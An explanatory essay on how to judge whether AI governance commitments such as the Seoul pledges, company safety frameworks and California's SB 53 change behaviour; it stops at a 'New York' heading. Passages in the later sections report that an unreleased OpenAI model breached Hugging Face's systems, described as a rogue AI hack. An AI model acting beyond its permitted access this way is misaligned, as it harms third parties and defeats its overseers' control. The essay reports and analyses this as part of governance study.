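# How to tell whether an AI governance commitment changes behaviour or only expresses intent

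## What it means for a commitment to change an outcome

AI governance commitments are promises by companies and governments about how they will build, test, release or regulate artificial intelligence. They take the form of pledges, summit declarations, company policies, oversight boards and laws. Any of these is called an instrument, and the company or government that makes the commitment is called its signatory, even if nothing was signed. Some commitments change what their signatories do, while others only state an intention.

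At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made a promise that could be read as changing their behaviour or as only expressing intent. They undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and for adding safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold. The text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also has a stronger clause, under which the companies would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

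There is a decent case that the promise worked. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published frameworks. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reports that companies announced more than half of the twelve in 2025. Companies therefore announced at least seven in the first three months of the year, and the deadline fell in the middle of that period. In December METR still counted twelve. A cluster of announcements around the deadline, with no increase afterwards, is roughly what one would expect if the deadline had some effect.

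Much the same facts also support the case against. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul (METR, *Published company policies*), and others may have had theirs in draft. Only ten of the original sixteen signatories are among the twelve companies that published frameworks. Four more companies joined after the summit, and six of the resulting twenty had published nothing, according to METR's list at the end of 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. The clause about not building a dangerous model fared worse than the deadline, since METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the sixteen had missed at least one component of what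 they promised.

### Compliance, effect and depth

Compliance is conduct that matches what a commitment's text requires, whatever the reason for it. Effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the commitment. Raustiala's *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000) makes nearly the same distinction for treaties, and its cases show how much the two can differ.

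For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at about what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so the quotas changed almost nothing even though recorded compliance was close to perfect. (The Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its figures.) After the Soviet collapse, falling industrial output reduced pollution in the successor states, which brought them into full compliance with environmental treaties that had played no part in the decline. Speed limits are the opposite case. Most American freeway traffic exceeds them, yet when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent within months. Most of the fast drivers came from other states, perhaps because they had heard that the limit was gone, so the increase is not a clean measure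 of the limit's effect. Still, the limit seems to have slowed some drivers, even though most people broke it.

The whaling quotas and the speed limits differ in depth, which is how far a commitment requires signatories to depart from what they would have done anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, that compliance with treaties is often high because the treaties require little change.

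An invented AI company puts numbers on this. It promises to test every new model for 30 days before release.

| | The promise had an effect | The promise had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | Without the promise, the company would have tested for 10 days. It tests for 30 and delays a launch to do so. | The company would have tested for 30 days anyway, because its largest customers insist on it. It tests for 30. |
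| **Broken** | Without the promise, the company would have tested for 10 days. It manages 22, then gives in to a rival's launch date. | Without the promise, the company would have tested for 10 days. It tests for 10. |

The effect is 20 days in the top left cell, 12 days in the bottom left, and zero in both cells on the right. The depth is 20 days in every cell except the one with the insistent customers, where it is zero. An auditor who checks only whether the company reached 30 days will pass the whole top row and fail the whole bottom row, and so will rank a promise that achieved nothing above one that added 12 days of testing.

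The right-hand column holds the expressive commitments, which state values or intentions but have no effect on their maker's conduct. An expressive commitment can be sincere, and the company with the insistent customers may believe every word of its pledge. But a public promise can mislead outsiders by giving the illusion of significant action where the company has changed nothing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) raises this risk about voluntary measures in general. One instrument can also contain promises that belong in different cells. In the Seoul text, the deadline for publishing may have led several companies to change their behaviour, while the clause about halting led none to do so.

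A promise can be deep and kept but still too small for the problem. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, accounts for this with a score: E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR), where AP is actual performance, NR is what would have happened with no regime, and CO is the best collective result. If the risk called for 60 days of testing, the company that kept its promise and tested for 30 days instead of 10 would score (30 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 0.4, and the one that stopped at 22 days would score 0.24. Young calls the measure attractive in concept but hard to put into practice. It is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how much testing the risk calls for.

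### Procedures, decisions and harm

A commitment might change the signatory's procedures, such as what it writes down, whom it appoints and which tests it runs. It might change decisions about models, such as whether to release one, delay it or restrict who can use it. And it might change how much harm occurs in the world. Procedures such as testing matter only for what they lead to, and success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at the next. Researchers on environmental governance similarly distinguish between output, outcome and impact, which *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* sets out.

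There is plenty of evidence that commitments change companies' procedures, because companies publish them, and some evidence that they change decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models after the companies could not rule out, through their own testing, that the models could help someone create a biological weapon. Safety frameworks are meant to produce such decisions, but this account comes from the developers, and a company that feared lawsuits or a scandal might have done the same without a framework.

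There is almost no evidence on whether commitments reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of twenty organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain, notes that no standardised outside audits exist, and says it is too early to assess in detail how the new AI laws have affected risk.

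A commitment's effect is harder to establish on a company's decisions than on its written procedures, and harder still on harm. This is partly because companies publish their frameworks but make release decisions in private meetings. The larger reason is that more outside causes are involved at each step. Only the company writes its procedures, but competitors, customers and regulators also influence its decisions, and harm depends on criminals, defenders and luck as well. Young makes the same point about treaties, where it is easier to estimate what would have happened without the treaty for outputs than for solved problems. Evidence from treaties also suggests that the effects themselves get smaller at each step. In one set of 37 cases that Young reviews, half of the regimes changed behaviour and 35 percent played a significant role in solving the problem.

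Severe AI harms are rare, which also makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of some catastrophe from 1 percent to half a percent. A year without catastrophe is then 99.5 percent likely with the safeguard and 99 percent likely without it, so one such year is almost no evidence either way. Ten years without catastrophe are about 95 percent likely with it and 90 percent likely without it, so even decades of records might not show that the safeguard had halved the risk.

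### Decoupling

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the policy's goal. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), which explains the gap between policy and practice without assuming bad faith. Organisations adopt offices, programmes and written policies partly because the law, the professions and public opinion expect any respectable organisation to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. But general rules fit particular jobs badly. Following them strictly would reduce efficiency and dropping them would reduce legitimacy, so the organisation keeps the rules but follows them only loosely in daily work.

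Meyer and Rowan also described what this looks like inside an organisation. Managers delegate to professionals and do not inspect their work closely. Goals become vague, nobody collects data on results, and inspections become ceremonial. They wrote that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients." They expected the pattern to be strongest where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as in schools more than in car factories. AI safety looks more like the school, because customers can see whether a model writes working code but not whether it would help a competent terrorist.

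Later work supports the caution about motives. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinationals and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or could arise without anyone intending it. So a company whose practice falls short of its framework has not necessarily lied.

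In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy says. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, found that some large American corporations that adopted share buyback programmes in the late 1980s and early 1990s never carried them out. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows its policy but gets no closer to its goal. For instance, an AI company might run every biology test in its framework, but the tests measure recall of textbook facts and reveal little about whether a novice could make a weapon. Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling is more common and more consequential. They list its costs as including increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and the diversion of resources from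 core goals.

A compliance check can expose a gap between policy and practice, but it will miss a gap between means and ends, where the signatory does everything it promised without achieving the intended result. Tightening the rules may even widen the second gap. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) argues this about sustainability labels. Where outsiders can hardly observe conduct or trace its results, standard-setters write concrete, uniform rules so that nobody can fake adoption, but such rules work poorly in varied and complicated conditions. An AI rule that fixed an exact list of tests would involve the same trade-off, because auditors could verify compliance easily but new models could outgrow the tests within months.

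### The instruments, and five questions to put to them

A voluntary pledge is a public promise with no penalty in its text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* lists eight that seven companies gave the White House in July 2023. A summit declaration is a joint statement by governments, such as the Seoul declaration of May 2024, which the G7, the EU, Singapore, Australia and South Korea backed, according to Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI*. A safety framework is a policy that a company writes for itself and can rewrite. Anthropic's dates from September 2023 and is now in at least its ninth version, according to METR's list. An ethics board or oversight committee gives particular people a say over decisions. For example, Nvidia's framework, published by the end of 2025,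 requires such a committee to approve models in the highest risk band.

Governments have stronger tools. An executive order directs government agencies until a president withdraws it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes one such order, which revoked the previous administration's AI safety requirements in January 2025. A law binds companies directly, as the EU AI Act has begun to do since it entered into force in 2024. A code of practice explains how to comply with a law, and the EU published one for general-purpose models in 2025. Voluntary and legal commitments can also overlap. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, a kind of document that was originally voluntary.

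Five questions apply to all of them, in this order:

1. What does the text promise? The Seoul companies agreed to publish a framework by a date, which anyone can check, and also "to work toward information sharing", which hardly anyone could fail to do.
2. What would a breach cost the signatory? The cost may be a fine, a lost contract or an embarrassing week in the press. Where it is close to nothing, the promise depends on the signatory continuing to want what it wanted on the day it signed.
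3. Did the signatory keep the promise? This is the question of compliance, and the answer is worth more when it comes from someone other than the signatory.
4. What would the signatory have done anyway? Without an estimate of this, a record of perfect compliance could belong to either cell in the top row of the table.
5. What happened at a costly test, meaning an occasion on which keeping the commitment would have cost the signatory money, time or position? Until one arrives, a company that means its promise and a company that does not can behave in exactly the same way.

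## Reading what the text actually promises

When the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, it summarised one of them as a promise, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy AI models whose risks the companies could not sufficiently mitigate. The summary left out that the clause covers only risks above thresholds each company sets in its own framework. A company with high enough thresholds could therefore keep the promise without ever holding back a model. Because summaries easily lose qualifications like this one, the first step is to read the full text of the commitment clause by clause.

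### Taking a text apart

A clause here means one action that one party undertakes. Drafters often pack several clauses into a sentence. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, one sentence about "current best practices" contains eight, from red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) to building systems that "help address the world's greatest challenges". Each needs its own entry, because almost any company can claim to meet the last while neglecting the first.

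For each clause, the reader writes down five things:

1. Who must do what, with the verb copied exactly. "Will", "should" and "aim to" differ a good deal in strength, and "may" is hardly a promise at all.
2. By when. This can be a date or an event, such as a model's release. Often there is neither.
3. How an outsider could see it. Anyone can read a published framework, but an internal review leaves no trace unless the company releases something about it.
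4. Who decides whether the party has done it.
5. Who may change the clause, and whether they have to announce the change.

A clause's qualifications often appear elsewhere in the document, so the two have to be read together. The Seoul definition of frontier AI comes in the closing paragraph and covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". That threshold rises as the field advances, so a model covered in 2024 could fall outside the commitments two years later without having become any safer. Companies also promise to be open about how they implement the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, and they judge for themselves when these exceptions apply. They also promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all", so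 a company could keep this promise by stating that no outsiders are involved.

The paragraph on dangerous models contains two promises. The first is that companies will set out processes for continuing with a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", where residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Strictly, this is a promise to write down a rule. The second is a promise to hold a model back altogether, which takes effect only if mitigations "cannot be applied". It covers every signatory and has no date. A company that believes a fix is six months away has arguably not met the condition. An outsider probably couldn't tell whether a company had kept this promise, since a company that abandons a dangerous model looks much like one that never trained it. Each company decides for itself whether the condition holds, and it may revise its whole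 approach as long as it publishes its reasons. Governments and other "trusted actors" have a part in defining the thresholds, but that provision uses "should" rather than "will".

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and three co-authors, proposes three scales for scoring international agreements that also work well for AI commitments. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules. An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, were binding and precise but gave third parties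 little authority.

The five answers provide most of the information needed for scoring. The verb and the document's legal status show how binding the commitment is. The action, the date and the visibility show how precise it is, and the last two answers also show whether anyone other than the signatory has a say.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, used a different scale, coding each provision of OpenAI's safety framework by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They concluded that the framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none. Their coding is most useful for showing who decides. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints the internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, and can reject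 the group's advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions.

Coggins and colleagues find that the framework demands nothing, but they reserve "demand" for mechanisms that nobody can work around. They point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file. Any voluntary document would fail that test, however strictly worded, so the finding is less informative than it sounds. Scoring obligation and precision separately avoids the problem, because a reader can then record that a text is not binding and still assess whether it is clear.

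### What the current frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, while one at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat. These thresholds are fairly precise. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The required response is much vaguer. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure but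 objected that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance.

The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model, but only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A company that had specified these in advance would not have to halt at all, although it would still need to implement them.

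This wording became important in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls and let other work continue. Whether that amounted to the promised halt depends on whether the new controls counted as a Critical standard, which the framework leaves OpenAI to decide. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Eleven days after the first warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as work to come. This broke no promise, because "expect" expresses a forecast rather than a commitment.

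Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) specifies the order of steps once a model reaches one of its capability thresholds for misuse. The company develops safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and releases the model outside Google only after "the appropriate governance function" finds that risk acceptable. The document does not identify that function or define acceptable risk. Its security levels are "recommended", and Google can instead conclude that whatever security it has applied is adequate. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged this version an improvement overall but found the new governance section thin and external accountability limited.

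The statements in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, first have to be sorted by who is supposed to act. The policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which do not commit Anthropic to acting alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced this design, some costly measures moved into that category, such as a high security standard called RAND Security Level 4, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The safety goals in the accompanying roadmap are detailed but not binding. Anthropic has since reported completing one of them, an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve safeguards. That task is specific enough, but only insiders can judge the result. A critic's close reading, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called flexibility the policy's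 fundamental design principle but still expected the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

Anthropic's policy goes further on delegation. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, has had the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

| Clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
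|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Voluntary | High on the date, low on the content | None, though anyone can check |
| Seoul: do not develop or deploy a model above the thresholds | Voluntary, with the strong verb "commit" | Low until the company defines its thresholds | None |
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical | Company policy | High on what triggers the halt, low on what ends it | None outside the company |
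| Google DeepMind: release only after a risk review | Company policy | High on the sequence, low on the standard | None outside the company |
| Anthropic: the trust approves outside reviewers | Company policy | High | Some, to the trust |

### Escape clauses

An escape clause is wording that lets a signatory suspend, weaken or reinterpret its obligation. It can be as short as the phrase "as appropriate". The best-known example in AI is the "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to its own, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information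 to validate that it is.

Outsiders would see the acknowledgement, although it has no deadline, and they could check the comparison with the rival if OpenAI shared good evidence. But OpenAI alone decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether overall risk has risen.

The provision appears still to be in force. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI designates a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under California's law and the EU code of practice. Under that document, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and there is no exception for what competitors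 do. It is unclear how a regulator would treat a release that relied on the exception in the voluntary document.

Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group ordinarily judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including what is publicly known about their safeguards. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment does not cover this factor. Google DeepMind has only this less visible kind of provision. Under its framework, a Google release probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards, and matching other companies' security may be enough. Anthropic's policy has at least one provision that lets competitors' behaviour strengthen its safeguards. GovAI reports that version 3.0 committed the company to match competitors' safeguards where these are more effective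 and cost about the same, and the current version still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The argument for such clauses is that a company acting alone may achieve little. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding a similar model loses the careful company customers and prevents little harm. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that a company bound by commitments its rivals don't match might fall behind, which would itself be bad for safety. A company under heavy pressure may also abandon an absolute promise, whereas OpenAI's clause at least obliges it to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards and to keep them stronger than the rival's.

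The main objection is that the least careful company determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective, and so could every other company with the same clause. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but five companies might each judge their own contribution to that risk too small to be meaningful, even if their combined contribution is meaningful. The company that decides whether the exception applies would also profit from the release. Coggins and colleagues read the framework as allowing the chief executive to deploy more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so.

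Clauses that let companies revise their commitments as they learn are easier to defend. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach because the science is still developing, and a company that discovers its tests are useless ought to be able to replace them. But a company could cite new learning to justify any weakening of its commitments. Requiring companies to publish their reasons helps, particularly if they must do so before the change takes effect. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework allows up to 30 days afterwards, which is long enough for the company to release a model under the new rules before anyone outside has read them.

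On balance, OpenAI's competitor clause is better drafted than Google DeepMind's equivalent, because using it should leave a public record. The clause would be stronger if someone outside the company had to confirm that its conditions were met.

### How a careful reading can mislead

A precise clause may require only what the signatory already does. Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year, which is a clear promise with a deadline. But its website lists new versions in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, so the company was already revising the document every seven to nine months. The clause would matter if Google lost interest in the framework, but so far it has required less than the company normally does. It still scores high for precision on the coding sheet, which doesn't measure depth.

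A vague clause can gain force when someone has to apply it. OpenAI's framework gives no number for "sufficiently minimize", but in September 2026 the company confirmed that Astra was Critical and had to explain why it could release the model anyway. *Path to Astra* (2026) cites, among other things, tests in which users tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of those requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions by the model. If OpenAI later released another Critical model that refused only 70 percent of such requests, critics could compare that with Astra's published figure. The precedent is weak because OpenAI chose the tests and can choose others next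 time, but it makes the phrase more specific than it was in 2025.

Law can do more than precedent to shape what a company promises. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's document for regulators includes harmful manipulation as a risk category again, although the company calls its approach there exploratory. The voluntary framework defines severe harm as starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the regulatory document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Much of the regulatory document is as loosely worded as the voluntary one, with phrases such as "acceptable levels" of risk and mitigations "as appropriate". But California requires large developers to comply with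 the frameworks they publish, so an official or a court could one day decide what those words oblige OpenAI to do.

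## Working out what it would cost to break the promise

A company can break even a clear promise with no escape clauses. Its incentive to do so depends on what it would gain and lose. Outsiders can roughly estimate both beforehand.

### The cost-of-breach condition

A signatory that cares only about its own interests will keep a promise if

G < p(qS + R)

where:

- G is the gain from breaking the promise, such as the profit from releasing a model early.
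- p is the chance that outsiders detect the breach.
- q is the chance that a detected breach leads to a formal penalty.
- S is the size of that penalty.
- R is everything else the signatory loses once the breach is known, including customers, staff, investors and political goodwill.

The company gets G whether or not anyone finds out. It loses R only if someone detects the breach, and it incurs the penalty S only if an enforcer then acts, so p multiplies everything on the right-hand side while q multiplies only S.

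An invented company could make an extra $40 million by skipping two weeks of promised tests. Outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out, and if they do, a regulator has a 50% chance of winning a $1 million penalty. The expected fine is 0.5 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $250,000. For the company to lose money by breaking its promise, its other expected losses must exceed $39.75 million. It suffers those losses only if outsiders find out, so R, the amount it would lose in that case, must exceed $79.5 million.

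Raising the fine to $10 million would hardly change this result, because R would still have to exceed $75 million. Certain detection would reduce the required R much more, to $39.5 million. For the fine alone to deter this breach, it would have to exceed $160 million.

Some of the inputs come from the notes made when reading the text. A clause that outsiders can observe has a higher p, and a precise clause has a higher q, because an enforcer can more easily prove that the company broke it. R is the hardest to estimate because it depends on how many customers would leave and how long people would remember the breach. The company's behaviour also depends on its own estimates, so managers who wrongly believe that nobody will notice a breach will act as if p were zero.

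G can change after the company has signed. If a rival's launch doubled the value of releasing early to $80 million, R would have to exceed $159.5 million. Competition may therefore make a promise no longer worth keeping, even if nobody at the company has become less honest.

### Conviction and staff pressure

Some company leaders would turn down the $40 million because they believe a careless release could kill people. The condition can include this as a further term, C, the value that leaders place on keeping their word. They then keep the promise if G − C < p(qS + R). C is not multiplied by p because a sincere person minds breaking a promise even when nobody will find out, so when p is zero, C is the only term that can outweigh G.

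Engineers who resign over a broken promise add to R, and those who talk to a journalist or a regulator raise p.

Adding conviction (C) to the calculation shows how much of it leaders need to keep a promise. If R in the example were $30 million, the expected loss from a breach would be $15.25 million, and the leaders would have to value their word at more than $24.75 million to keep the promise. Some leaders might, but outsiders can't measure C, and a new chief executive or a nervous investor could quickly reduce it, so a commitment that relies on it is fragile.

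### Cheap talk, tied hands and sunk costs

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nothing enforces it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker knows something the listener does not. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, which could represent how safe an AI model is. Suppose a company would like regulators to treat its model as 0.05 safer than it is. The regulators expect exaggeration, so they cannot rely on an exact figure. The company can still credibly tell them which of three bands the model falls into, and the top band runs from about 0.47 to 1. If the company wants the model treated as 0.25 safer or more, the regulators learn nothing from what it tells them.

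Crawford and Sobel were writing about facts rather than promises, but a company that makes a pledge is also reporting something only it knows: its intentions. Their result suggests that an unenforced pledge can be informative if the company wants nearly the same thing as the public. When companies could make a lot of money by breaking the pledge, sincere and insincere ones will make the same pledge.

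A company can make its promise more believable by giving up some of its freedom. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that the power to bind oneself is an advantage, because others can then rely on one's promises. He counted the right to be sued among a corporation's useful legal privileges, since few people would lend to a company they could not take to court.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to show that it means a threat. A government ties its hands when it arranges to be worse off if it later backs down, for example by staking its reputation in public. It sinks costs when it spends money it will not get back, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because they are worse off only if they back down. However, this also makes war more likely.

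An AI company ties its hands when it gives outside auditors permission to publish whatever they find, which raises both p and R. It sinks costs when it spends $30 million on a testing laboratory. That money is gone whether or not the company keeps its promise, so it doesn't add to the cost of breaking it. The spending is still evidence of sincerity if a company planning to break the promise would not have thought the laboratory worth buying. The laboratory may also make the promised tests quicker and cheaper, which reduces the gain from skipping them.

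Lobbying for regulation is harder to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that the company had lobbied against a year earlier. The request does not constrain OpenAI unless California strengthens the law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

The kinds of instrument differ in which terms they change:

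| Instrument | Chance of detection (p) | Formal penalty (q and S) | Other losses (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Higher if the signatory must publish something | None in the text | Some, if the press and customers remember the pledge |
| Summit declaration | Higher if a later summit reviews progress | None | Mostly diplomatic embarrassment |
| Safety framework | Higher, because critics can compare it with each release | None on its own, but state law can add one | Larger, because the company chose the words |
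| Ethics board | Higher if members see internal decisions | Usually none | Higher if members can resign publicly |
| Executive order | Higher if agencies must report | Usually none for companies | Political, until a president withdraws the order |
| Law, or a code of practice linked to one | Higher with reporting duties and protected whistleblowers | Fines, and sometimes limits on selling a model | Larger, because the company has broken the law |

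Six companies made a joint commitment at the White House in September 2026, with no announced enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. S is zero for a promise like that, unless some other law applies.

### How a voluntary statement acquires legal force

Other laws sometimes apply. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, including deceptive statements that a company had no duty to make. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about the privacy of their information. It paid no fine, but the settlement placed it under an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. S can therefore be close to zero the first time a company deceives people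 and very large if it does so again.

Breaking a promise is not automatically deceptive, because the company may have meant it at the time. It is easier to prove that a company lied about tests it claimed to have run than to prove it never intended to run tests it promised. Published reports on released models therefore create more legal exposure than pledges.

US states have similar laws. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, invoking the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than a fine, though the state still has to prove its case.

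Securities law protects investors against materially false statements. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a total of $400,000 to settle allegations that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Statements of principle carry much less legal risk. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaching its standards of conduct, and shareholders sued, arguing that the company's praise for its own ethics had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, largely because it considered such statements aspirational.

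These laws will matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public, because a fall in the share price gives thousands of investors a reason to search old safety statements for errors. Duball reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" relating to its chatbots. But the laws that can make a precise promise more costly to break also give a company's lawyers a reason to replace "we will" with "we aim to".

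### California

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, deals with part of this problem by requiring the largest developers to have a safety framework and follow it. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

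The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The section on penalties does not explain how to count violations. This matters because the invented company would have to expect about 160 violations before the fines alone deterred it.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), late changes to the bill lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The larger fine would have made little difference in the example. Losing the audits probably matters more, because audits make a breach more likely to be detected, and so make every other consequence more likely too.

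Whistleblowers could make up for some of that loss. The law bars companies from retaliating against employees who report violations to the attorney general, but it covers only those whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The late changes also left out contractors. Winshell (2025) criticised the narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The headline slightly overstates the problem, because the law leaves in place California's general whistleblower statute, which also protects other employees who report violations.

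A larger weakness is that each company writes the rules it must follow. According to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards. A company that finds its framework inconvenient can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It usually loses less this way than by breaking the old version, so companies may revise their frameworks more often than they violate them. Still, having to justify the change publicly puts some of R at stake.

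*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the California law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while giving public bodies the means to check what they claim. It concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The second gap has already appeared in practice, since the law did not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or a link to catastrophic risk.

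### New York

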